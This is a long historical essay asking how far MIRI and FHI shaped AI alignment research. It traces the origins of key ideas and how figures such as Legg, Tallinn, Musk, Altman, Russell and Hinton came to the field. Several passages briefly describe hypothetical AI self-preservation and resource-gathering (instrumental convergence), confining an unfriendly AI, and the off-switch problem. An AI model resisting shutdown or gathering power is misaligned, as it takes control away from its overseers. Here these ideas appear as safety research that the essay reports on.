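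Bostrom discusses Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as one way to choose a machine's values, and Bostrom's chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion uses terms and arguments from Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson. Another central idea, that machines with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources, owes a good deal to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He presented it in 2008 at a conference that Ben Goertzel organized while he was MIRI's director of research. Bostrom developed the argument under the name "instrumental convergence".

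But Bostrom had one of the book's most important ideas, the orthogonality thesis, before Yudkowsky accepted it. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. In December 1998, Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians mailing list that people could rely on superhuman minds to do whatever was objectively moral. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent humans are wicked.

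MIRI did not exist at the time, so Bostrom can't have got the idea there. He did not immediately persuade Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI two years later on the assumption that Bostrom had questioned, though the exchange may have contributed to Yudkowsky's later change of mind. Each man seems to have been able to reach the idea without the other's institution.

During the same exchange, Bostrom said he hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on how to control a superintelligence. No such paper seems to have appeared, and his full treatment of the subject, a book, came out nearly sixteen years later. This is weak evidence, but it fits the view that he needed time and colleagues more than ideas. FHI gave him both. He had no teaching duties, a study group there discussed the book as he wrote it, and people at FHI's January 2011 conference received an early manuscript.

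### What the institutions claim for themselves

FHI's closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down*, is fairly modest, listing AI alignment among ten ideas whose "germination" the institute was involved in. Sandberg, who doesn't claim to be unbiased, admits that his list of topics may look like claiming credit. He says that associates outside the institute did most of the work of building a field for many of those topics.

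He does claim too much in one passage, where he lists concepts "originally invented at FHI". His examples include existential risk, astronomical waste (the argument that delay and extinction would each forfeit an enormous future) and differential technological development (advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones). Bostrom deserves credit for these ideas, but he had published all three by 2003, two years before FHI opened, so they would have existed without it. Yudkowsky had described something close to differential technological development in 2001.

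In January 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that he had cited no major works on the subject because, as far as he could tell, there were none. Good's papers and Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI already existed. Yudkowsky later gave Bostrom more credit. *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, a page he wrote with others, calls the book the original and only book-length introduction to the basics of alignment theory. MIRI had spent fourteen years on the problem without producing a comparable book.

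### Would FHI have turned to AI without MIRI?

Bostrom was interested in AI long before FHI's delay in taking it up, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that FHI needed a push from MIRI. In 1997 he listed superintelligence as one of three problems that philosophers could usefully work on, and the next year he published an estimate of when it might arrive. Much of the delay was due to funding. Bostrom complained at the time that FHI had too few private donors and had to "chase academic funding pots", which forced it to do less relevant work. He said that with unrestricted money he would probably choose much the same research as someone with MIRI's outlook.

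Both obstacles were easing by 2011. The enhancement project had ended, and academics' positions on the ethics of enhancement had hardened. The Martin School then provided a further £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 to study long-range technological change. Ough links the new focus to AI's recovery in the early 2010s, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Bostrom had begun his book and FHI had held its first AI conference before the neural network breakthrough of 2012.

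The best argument that MIRI was needed is the growth of Bostrom's chapter on AI, which Sandberg says outgrew the rest of the book because the issue proved much deeper and wider than Bostrom had expected. Some of that depth came from Yudkowsky, who by 2009 had written about goals, self-improvement and human error for most of a decade. If Bostrom had found only the work of Good and Vinge and his own early papers, the AI material might have remained a single chapter. He could have worked out much of what was missing himself, and Hanson and Omohundro would still have been writing. But he would have had to do it while running an institute that also studied pandemics, particle accelerators and the ethics of memory.

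Without MIRI, FHI would probably still have made AI a main subject, and a book like *Superintelligence* would probably have appeared one to four years later than it did. The book would probably have contained less guidance for engineers on how to specify a machine's goals. However, FHI would not have replaced LessWrong. Overcoming Bias might still have become Hanson's personal blog, but it would have attracted fewer people who wanted to spend their careers on alignment.

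### Would anyone have listened to MIRI without FHI?

MIRI had trouble persuading outsiders that it was competent. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed MIRI, the interviewer saw little in its record that seemed "impressive" and had little sense of whether it had the right team. MIRI's representative answered partly by naming rich technologists who supported it. So MIRI could win over some influential people directly, but their support didn't settle the interviewer's doubts.

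The institute sometimes quoted FHI to make its case. In 2012 it answered a long critique by GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. To explain why existential risk matters so much, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* quotes Bostrom, on the grounds that he had put it about as well as anyone could. This was a debt to Bostrom more than to FHI, because he had been making the argument since 2002. Without FHI, the institute could still have quoted him, though he might have been a less prominent philosopher.

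Some evidence suggests that MIRI could have reached academics without help. The philosopher David Chalmers took part in a Singularity Summit and in 2010 published a long paper on the intelligence explosion, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted an entire issue to it. But Chalmers had also visited FHI, so his interest may not have come from MIRI alone. MIRI was also becoming more academic. By March 2012 it had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. FHI, which had started with academic respectability, had meanwhile moved towards AI, so either institution could have replaced the other more easily in 2012 than in 2006.

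Even then, MIRI could not easily have matched FHI's ability to bring AI researchers to respectable venues. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke at the 2011 conference in Oxford, and Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another Oxford conference that FHI hosted in September 2013. Cambridge gained a centre for existential risk in 2012, but FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set it up and became its first executive director, so it does not count as an independent replacement.

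Bostrom's book would have been even harder to replace. James Barrat, a documentary maker, published a popular book with much the same warning in 2013, and it got far less attention. Bostrom was an Oxford professor, a university press published his book, and it came out a year later, when the boom in neural networks was further along. It is hard to tell how much each of these advantages mattered, and Bostrom would have kept some of them without FHI. He would probably have written about superintelligence from an ordinary philosophy post, more slowly and with fewer colleagues to correct him. That might have delayed serious academic attention by two to five years, while MIRI's online readership would have kept growing.

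## Did the people who built and paid for the field come to it through MIRI or FHI?

A few people controlled most of the early money and ran the most important companies, so much of the credit depends on who persuaded them. Ten of them make a reasonable test of whether MIRI or FHI did. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, a London company that set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk paid for early work. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and runs it, and Holden Karnofsky steered Open Philanthropy's grants. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were among the first researchers to study safety in modern neural networks.

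Each of them had to acquire two beliefs: that machines as capable as people might arrive within their lifetimes, and that such machines would be hard to control. People often got these beliefs from different sources. Ray Kurzweil's popular books, for example, convinced many readers of the first but left them hopeful about the result.

### DeepMind's founders

Legg got his forecast from Kurzweil. He told TIME in 2023 that more than twenty years earlier, while working as a software engineer, he had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and settled on a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university in 2003 to study AI. He gave the same date in a 2011 interview, when most of his colleagues still found it absurd, which makes it less likely that he misremembered the forecast. In 2022 he recalled on the company's podcast, *DeepMind*, that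 researchers in those years treated AGI as "lunatic fringe", and that some rolled their eyes and walked away when he raised it.

A talk Legg gave in London on Halloween 2009 helps explain why he worried, which Kurzweil's book doesn't. Wood (2009) described the talk two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. On his last slide, Legg imagined the early 2020s. Desktop computers would do a million billion calculations a second, and researchers would understand both deep neural networks and how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be building brain-like AI, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster, but there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

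"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, and Legg knew MIRI's work well. He had won a $10,000 prize from its Canadian branch, but he disagreed with the institute's strategy. On his blog in 2009, he compared its plan for a single, provably correct design to betting on one horse. He wanted a parent organization that would back several AGI teams, as a venture capital firm does, and concentrate on safety once one of them made serious progress. In 2011 he nevertheless ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

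Legg seems to have accepted MIRI's description of the problem but rejected its solution. He might have started to worry without MIRI, since he had spent most of a decade expecting human-level machines. But Kurzweil had expected them for longer and remained optimistic, so expecting them doesn't always lead to worry.

Hassabis also wanted to build AGI for reasons of his own. He was a chess prodigy and a video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. According to one *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg, whom he met in 2009, was his link to the circle around Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. The signs that Hassabis worried about control date from after that meeting. He spoke at FHI's conference on AI in January 2011, and when he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he bargained for a committee to oversee how the company used its technology.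 He probably learned to take the danger seriously from Legg, and so indirectly from MIRI, but the evidence is thin.

MIRI also helped DeepMind find its first investor. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider reports that Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel. He talked to him about chess at a party in Thiel's house, and Thiel agreed to a proper meeting the next day. Thiel eventually invested about $2.25 million. According to another *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, Thiel liked the company partly because it was contrarian, and had stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

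Someone who prepares for a year to meet a particular investor would probably have found another way to reach him. Without the summit, DeepMind might have started a year or so later, or with less money. The meeting helped DeepMind work on building AGI. It didn't directly change how many people worried about controlling AGI, though DeepMind's progress later alarmed some of them.

### Three investors

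Thiel had been on the Extropians mailing list, so he could have met these ideas before either institution existed. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a moderator from MIRI asked a panel when they had realized they wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel answered that he had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he found out about the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". This sounds more like excitement about a technology than fear of it. He has since likened effective altruists to the Antichrist. MIRI gave Thiel something to fund, but there is little evidence that it made him worry about controlling AI.

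The evidence is much better for Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. He has often said that he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, arranged to meet him in California, and talked with him for about four hours. He then became one of MIRI's main donors. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price gave an account in 2013 that supports the date. He wrote that when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen two years earlier, Tallinn told him that, in pessimistic moments, he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. That was before the neural network breakthrough of 2012 and well before *Superintelligence*, so neither can have caused his concern.

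Tallinn also corrects people who exaggerate his role. In reply to a post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that the claim was moderately misleading, because his fund had missed the first round of investment and ended up with only about 1 percent of the company. His testimony about Yudkowsky is as close to conclusive evidence as one can reasonably expect, because he names the writer and the year and had no need to flatter MIRI.

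Musk was worried about AI before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, though he is the person most often said to have been converted by it. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, Musk met Hassabis through Thiel in 2012, heard from him that AI might be a threat, and put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on its work. In June 2014, Musk told CNBC that he had invested in AI for that reason. The book may well have strengthened his concern. Ough reports that Musk praised it in public and soon became a donor to FHI.

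Musk's concern about AI also didn't begin with his July 2015 argument with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, because he had promised money for safety research six months earlier. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens its history of the AI race with that argument, when the two men disagreed at Musk's 44th birthday party about whether AI endangered humanity.

Musk became worried about AI through Hassabis and Thiel, whom Yudkowsky had introduced to each other, so MIRI played an indirect but fairly replaceable part. Musk knew Page well and would have heard about DeepMind by January 2014 at the latest, when Google bought it. He also read a lot of science fiction. He could easily have become worried without MIRI or FHI, a year or two later than he did.

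### Altman's statement

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. "Certainly he got many of us interested in AGI," he wrote, adding that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

The statement deserves some suspicion. Yudkowsky had spent years warning people not to build AGI and was publicly criticizing OpenAI, so Altman may have said that Yudkowsky sped it up to tease him. But the claim about DeepMind matches Mallaby's account, which is part of why the claim about OpenAI is plausible. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google's lead came largely from DeepMind, so without DeepMind, Altman and Musk would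 have had much less reason to start a rival.

Altman's own writing from the time mentions Bostrom more than Yudkowsky. In February 2015, soon after taking charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thanked several people for reading drafts, among them Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director. The essay's text suggests that Bostrom's book, written at Oxford, persuaded him, but the acknowledgements show that he was also talking to people in MIRI's circle.

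Others at OpenAI had read Yudkowsky too. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a dinner in November 2023 at which Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had programmed half the people at OpenAI to believe in the danger. A few days later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, although he soon returned. Thiel was exaggerating, and he disliked Yudkowsky's influence, but he had known Yudkowsky for almost twenty years.

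### A funder and three researchers

Karnofsky met the argument through MIRI and at first rejected it. In 2011 GiveWell interviewed MIRI, and Karnofsky published a long exchange with Tallinn, who defended the institute. His critique followed in 2012. By 2016 he listed AI risk as one of three important subjects on which he had changed his mind, and Open Philanthropy began to fund work on it on a large scale. Because his views were recorded at several points along the way, his case is more informative than a story about one memorable book. MIRI introduced him to the argument, but he came to agree with it only after several more years of conversations with researchers and progress in AI.

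Christiano, one of those researchers, was posting on LessWrong as a student by December 2010, when he proposed using cryptography to confine an "unfriendly" AI. In 2013 he published a paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky and two others. Both his vocabulary and his first collaborators in the field came from MIRI. He later moved away from MIRI's approach, and at OpenAI he led the development of a method for training AI systems from human judgments of their behaviour. Jan Leike, who worked on the same method at DeepMind, had spent time at FHI, so FHI can claim some credit for it too.

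Amodei's route into the field is harder to determine. He has named Kurzweil as an early influence, and as a biophysicist he approached AI through the brain. In October 2013, a year before he took his first job in deep learning, at the Chinese company Baidu, he joined Karnofsky and another researcher, Jacob Steinhardt, in a long discussion of MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. He clearly knew the argument before he saw large neural networks improve at first hand, but it is unclear which of the two convinced him.

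There is even less evidence about Olah. By August 2015 he was working at Google, and that month he attended an effective altruism conference where Musk and Bostrom discussed AI with MIRI's executive director. He had held a fellowship from Thiel's foundation a few years before. Neither the conference nor the fellowship shows what first persuaded him.

These four men knew one another well. Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Steinhardt wrote the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two others. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI the next year, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, that they shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. *Concrete Problems* came largely from Google and OpenAI and avoided talk of superintelligence, so it looked like a mainstream alternative to MIRI, but most of its authors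 had spent years arguing with MIRI or its supporters.

The table gives the most likely route for each of the ten. The dates are for early evidence of engagement with the subject, and the engagement may have begun earlier.

| Person | Early dated evidence | Most likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | London talk, 2009 | **MIRI**, though his forecast came from Kurzweil |
| Jaan Tallinn | Taxi ride with Price, 2011 | **MIRI** |
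| Paul Christiano | LessWrong post, 2010 | **MIRI** |
| Holden Karnofsky | GiveWell interview, 2011 | **MIRI**, after long disagreement |
| Elon Musk | CNBC interview, June 2014 | **Both**: MIRI at second hand, then Bostrom's book |
| Sam Altman | Essay, February 2015 | **Both** |
| Peter Thiel | Donations to MIRI, 2005–06 | **Neither**: the Extropian circle |
| Demis Hassabis | Talk at FHI, 2011 | **Unclear**, perhaps MIRI through Legg |
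| Dario Amodei | Discussion with MIRI, 2013 | **Unclear** |
| Chris Olah | Effective altruism conference, 2015 | **Unclear** |

None of the ten seems to have come to the field through FHI alone. The institute's widest influence began with *Superintelligence*, and most of them were already concerned by then. FHI made the subject more respectable to discuss, as Altman's essay shows, but others had usually raised it first.

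None of the people who built and paid for the field clearly came to it independently of MIRI, FHI and their shared origins. Thiel comes closest, but he belonged to the mailing list that the founders of both institutions came from.

### Cambridge, Boston and Puerto Rico

By 2015 several other organizations were working on the danger from AI. Tallinn helped to start two of the most important, so those two aren't clear evidence that the cause didn't need MIRI or FHI.

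Tallinn's taxi ride with Price led to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, which they founded in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees. Of the three, Rees has the best claim to independence from MIRI and FHI. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he had given civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100, mainly because small groups could misuse biological and other technologies. But he didn't help found an institute until nine years later, and he did so with Tallinn. Without Tallinn, Cambridge might still have got a centre for studying catastrophes, perhaps some years later, and it would probably have studied pandemics first.

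In 2014, Tallinn and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area with three others. One of them, Viktoriya Krakovna, was a doctoral student active in the LessWrong community. Tegmark already had contacts at both FHI and MIRI. He and Bostrom had published a short paper in 2005 on the odds of a cosmic catastrophe, and he had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2011.

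In January 2015 the new institute held a private conference in Puerto Rico. It invited AI researchers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and the people who had been writing about superintelligence. Hassabis, Legg, Musk, Bostrom and people from MIRI attended. The institute did not allow journalists in, which made it easier for researchers to discuss a subject many of their colleagues still found embarrassing. Afterwards it published an open letter that thousands of people signed. The letter was mild enough for almost anybody in the field to accept: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Tegmark, Stuart Russell and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the accompanying list of research topics. Within days Musk pledged the money for a grants programme, which Ough calls the first major funding for AI safety. Open Philanthropy later added to it.

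The conference mattered because it let established researchers learn that others they respected took the problem seriously. Tegmark could call such a meeting, and MIRI could not, because he was a well-known physicist with no stake in the older quarrels. But Tallinn was his partner, an FHI researcher helped him set the agenda, and Bostrom's book had just made the subject respectable.

The Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy's programme are therefore not four independent confirmations, because each had at least one founder or leader whom Yudkowsky had influenced directly or through a friend. This doesn't prove that they needed Yudkowsky, since some of these people might have come to the cause some other way. But the existence of these organizations provides very little evidence about what would have happened without him.

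### Waves of recruits

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, sorts the people in the field into four waves by when they arrived. He counts eleven founders before about 2015: Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman, Scott Alexander, Karnofsky, Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Wei Dai, Legg and Geoff Anders. He puts Christiano and Olah in a second wave, who joined or supported the founders in the same period. The third wave, which includes Ngo himself, arrived between the Puerto Rico conference and about 2020, as the field became more professional. Newcomers make up the fourth. Ngo warns that he based his lists on fuzzy intuitions and gossip, but six of his eleven founders held posts or affiliations at MIRI or FHI, a large share for two organizations with a handful of staff each.

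Ngo thinks that the early arrivals still do much of the best thinking, and he now attributes their success more to ability than to luck. One person replied that there was a suspicious amount of "social contagion" among those who joined before ChatGPT. About a dozen people who attended the replier's university college between 2017 and 2020 now work full time on AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. If each of them had worked out the danger alone, we would expect them to be spread more evenly across the colleges. More likely, a few became interested and then got the others interested. Ngo admits that he too needed a lot of reassurance from people he respected before he joined.

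Another participant in the discussion agreed with Ngo that people who need a softened message or social reassurance are seldom the clearest thinkers, and added that none of the latecomers they most admired had needed any outreach. The same person thought that Yudkowsky's Sequences were still having good effects, so these remarks don't make MIRI less important. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent researchers describe his warnings and his Harry Potter story as formative in their decision to join the field. Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, but the article criticizes the field's closeness, and there is no obvious reason it would exaggerate his influence.

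Contagion makes the founders matter more, because everyone they recruited could recruit others. Suppose that the number of people working on alignment doubles every D years, and that without the two institutions it would have started smaller by a factor of k. The field would then reach any given size later by:

delay = D × log₂(k)

Bostrom, Hanson and Dai were all interested in the subject before FHI existed. If they would have taken it up anyway but the other eight founders would not, the field would have started with 3 founders instead of 11. With an invented doubling time of two years, that is a delay of 3.7 years. If Legg and Yudkowsky would also have come anyway, the delay falls to 2.3 years. Both delays are short, even though the field loses most of its founders, because a group that doubles quickly soon makes up for a smaller start.

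The formula treats all founders as equally influential, but they weren't. Losing Yudkowsky's writing would have slowed recruitment as well as reducing the number of people who started it. The formula also assumes that people join only after meeting someone already in the field, so it overstates the delay if people were becoming alarmed on their own.

### Would something else have persuaded them?

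People who explain how they changed their minds tend to name a book or a conversation, because these are easier to remember than a gradual change. Musk and Altman both praised *Superintelligence*, and both had been in contact with people from the same circle before or while they read it. The book probably gets some credit that belongs to those conversations and to the recent progress that made a long book about machine intelligence seem worth reading.

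The sample is also biased in a way that makes MIRI's influence look more widespread than it was. All ten were prominent in or near one social circle, and the people who wrote its history mostly knew them. A professor who began to worry about AI in 2012 without having heard of Yudkowsky, mentioned it to two colleagues and went back to other work would not appear in Ngo's list or in anyone's biography.

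The ten were also unusually easy to persuade. Legg and Amodei had read Kurzweil, Thiel already wanted to hear about the Singularity, and Musk had spent years planning for humanity to survive on another planet. Films such as *The Terminator* had made the basic fear widely familiar, but a receptive person also needed a detailed argument that stood up to questioning, and a place to send money or apply for work. Critics of the movement sometimes argue from this familiarity that governments and religious leaders would have warned about AI in much the same words if no safety movement had existed, but *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and did not lead its viewers to found research institutes.

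Since the early 2000s, MIRI had offered both an argument that AI could be dangerous and somewhere to donate. It is hard to name another source that would have done the same for Tallinn in 2009. He could have read Vinge or Joy, but neither had an organization he could join or fund. FHI could have given him the argument and somewhere to donate, and he did visit it, so removing MIRI alone might have delayed him by only a year or two. Without either organization, he would probably have been delayed until AI progress became front-page news. Musk, Altman and Amodei were following that progress closely and would have needed less prompting. All three would probably have taken an interest in the danger by about 2016 or 2017, but they would have found few people who had already thought about it.

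## Would deep learning's progress have alarmed AI researchers without them?

Thousands of AI researchers were watching the same progress as Musk, Altman and Amodei, and most of them had no connection to MIRI or FHI. Perhaps that progress was the main reason people became worried, and the two institutions were just early to a concern the whole field would have reached anyway. If so, there should be researchers who heard the arguments about AI risk but stayed calm until the machines improved, and others who became worried without hearing the arguments. The first group is easy to find, but the second is much harder, partly because almost every senior researcher had come across the arguments by the time the machines were impressive.

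The modern run of progress began in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto entered in an image-recognition contest. It got about 15 percent of the images wrong, against 26 percent for the next best entry. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, years before most experts expected. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained only to predict the next word of a text, yet it could add numbers, summarize articles and write essays. ChatGPT brought such a model to the public in November 2022, and the stronger GPT-4 followed in March 2023. By 2026 the best models could work for many hours on software and mathematics with little help. Much of this progress came from bigger computers. Burden et al. reproduce a chart showing that the computing power behind leading systems doubled about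 every two years until 2010, about every six months until 2015, and about every ten months after that.

### The panel of 2008–09

Established researchers had already spent months in 2008 and 2009 considering whether people might lose control of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, set up a panel on AI's long-term future in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members included Oren Etzioni, whose 1994 paper on safe software agents had not started a wider field, as well as Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng. AAAI asked them to review concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", among other subjects. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975.

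Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Members wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, but the subgroup on control recommended telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Selman later said the mood was that the subject was interesting but "it's all academic", in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), which is Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom under another title. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup, was less comfortable and said that being 99 percent certain of fifty safe years felt to him like hubris. He also wrote in an email about the report that nobody should dismiss an AI chain reaction within a few decades, and that he was trying his very hardest to make one happen.

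The chairs' comparison with 1975 helps explain why they felt no urgency. The biologists had been responding to a sudden new ability to alter genes. The chairs wrote that AI researchers, by contrast, openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. The chairs had standing, the support of a professional association and the right question, but they did not found a field. On this evidence, mainstream researchers would not have started one before 2010 without help.

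Outsiders also helped prompt the panel. Horvitz told The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that the association would sooner or later have to make a statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati". He had known I. J. Good, and was struck that people outside the field were now studying Good's paper on the intelligence explosion like a Bible. AAAI's description of the study cites Good and Vinge, the chairs' report mentions Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and its forthcoming film adaptation, and the newspaper article adds Bill Joy. None of the three mentions MIRI. The institute's Singularity Summits must have drawn more attention to these ideas, but Kurzweil's bestseller would probably have been enough to get the panel started.

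In early 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out, Horvitz proposed a programme at Stanford University that would report on AI every five years for a century. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 18 topics for it, including loss of control. He asked what paths might lead to a dangerous superintelligence and what research would help. He also thought that studies might calm people by showing that the outcomes they feared were infeasible, and he expected that delays in putting AI to good use would remain the bigger problem. The programme's first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. Without MIRI and FHI, mainstream attention in those years would probably have been regular, broad and fairly relaxed, as it was in this programme.

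Some of the panel's members changed their minds. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the panel, Selman wrote that many AI researchers now thought progress was speeding up dramatically. His main reason was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. The robot car that won a desert race in 2005 had driven nearly blind, and researchers had worked on planning and reasoning for decades on the assumption that somebody else would supply the perception. Deep learning had now supplied it, using ideas from the 1980s and far more computing power, which few researchers had predicted. Mitchell had gone to Asilomar thinking that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. By 2015 he no longer saw the gaping holes in the field that he had seen 25 years earlier.

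Selman had considered the same question twice and named better machines as the main reason for the change. That is strong evidence that capability mattered, but not conclusive, because the people warning about AI had also become louder and more respectable in those five years. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped found, published Selman's slides. In them he recommends "Friendly AI by design", Yudkowsky's term, but credits the idea to Stuart Russell.

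### Stuart Russell and the name "alignment"

Russell, a professor at Berkeley, would have been the most likely person to start the field without MIRI or FHI. He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its first edition, in 1995, had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, which raised the possibility of trouble but reached no firm conclusion. The 2003 edition listed the end of the human race among the possible results.

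The third edition, published in 2009, also discussed Omohundro's work and Yudkowsky's chapter from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. Russell had therefore encountered both institutions' ideas about four years before he acted on them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he dates his change of mind to 2013, when he became convinced that the issue belonged in mainstream AI research and might be the most important one facing humanity. He spoke at FHI's Oxford conference that September and gave a public talk in London two months later. In the spring of 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out, he published a warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

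Progress seems to have affected him too. He told The New Yorker that nearly all his contemporaries had seen advances they hadn't expected. His example was a four-legged robot that recovered its balance after one of its designers tried to kick it over. He also began telling colleagues about Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

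Russell also had a technical idea to start from, inverse reinforcement learning, which he had proposed in 1998. A system using it watches someone's behavior and infers what reward that person is pursuing, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning system is given a reward and learns how to behave. He had meant it mainly as a way to study animals and people. Years later, he and his Berkeley colleagues applied a related idea to the off-switch problem, which MIRI's researchers and Armstrong had struggled with.

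In their 2016 version, a robot is considering an action worth U to its owner, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide. An owner who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so proposing it is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off. Suppose U has a 60 percent chance of being 10 and a 40 percent chance of being −20. Acting at once is worth −2 on average and switching off is worth 0, but proposing is worth 6. The robot therefore has its own reason to let the owner switch it off. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain about U, and it weakens if the owner makes mistakes. But Russell's group took the problem from "Corrigibility", so they were partly answering a question that the two institutions had posed.

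Russell also seems to have named the field. A MIRI staff member later recalled that Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute in 2014. Such recollections are often unreliable, but MIRI might have wanted this credit for itself, and two documents from that year are consistent with the account. In an online discussion that November, Russell called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and in December MIRI titled its research agenda "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had expressed the idea decades earlier, saying that people would need to keep a computer's goals "attuned with our own", though he doubted that this would be difficult.

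Without MIRI and FHI, Russell would probably still have taken up AI alignment, perhaps between 2014 and 2018. He had been asking the question since 1995 and could see deep learning's progress. He would have had fewer people to discuss it with, and his textbook's readers would have learned about the danger only from Good and Vinge.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did more than almost anyone to develop deep learning, and in 2023 both said publicly that it might lead to catastrophe. Both had heard the safety movement's arguments years before, but because neither had worked for the movement, people often cite them as proof that progress in deep learning is enough by itself to alarm researchers.

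In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at a machine learning meeting at the Royal Society in London. Bostrom, who also spoke there, had complained earlier that day that people either thought the problem hopeless or expected it to solve itself, and that both groups used this as a reason to do nothing. Hinton told him that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people, but said that human-level AI would arrive no sooner than 2070. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". A reporter then asked whether people could control such a machine. Hinton said that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, and gave a baby controlling its mother as the exception.

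Eight years later he gave almost the same answer, including the example of the baby, to Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*. He had therefore believed for at least eight years that a smarter machine would be hard to control. But he now thought that machines might become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five", rather than in 2070 at the earliest. He said that Google's language model PaLM had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny.

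Hinton's other reason came from his own research on hardware. He had been trying to make low-power, brain-like machines learn, and concluded that digital machines had an advantage brains could never match. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) explained that thousands of identical copies of a network can each study different data, then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their connections. People have to share knowledge by talking, and Bengio estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second. Little of this argument came from MIRI or FHI. In The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton admitted that other people had seen the danger 20 years earlier, and said he had been slow to see it because neural networks were then so primitive that worrying about them seemed silly.

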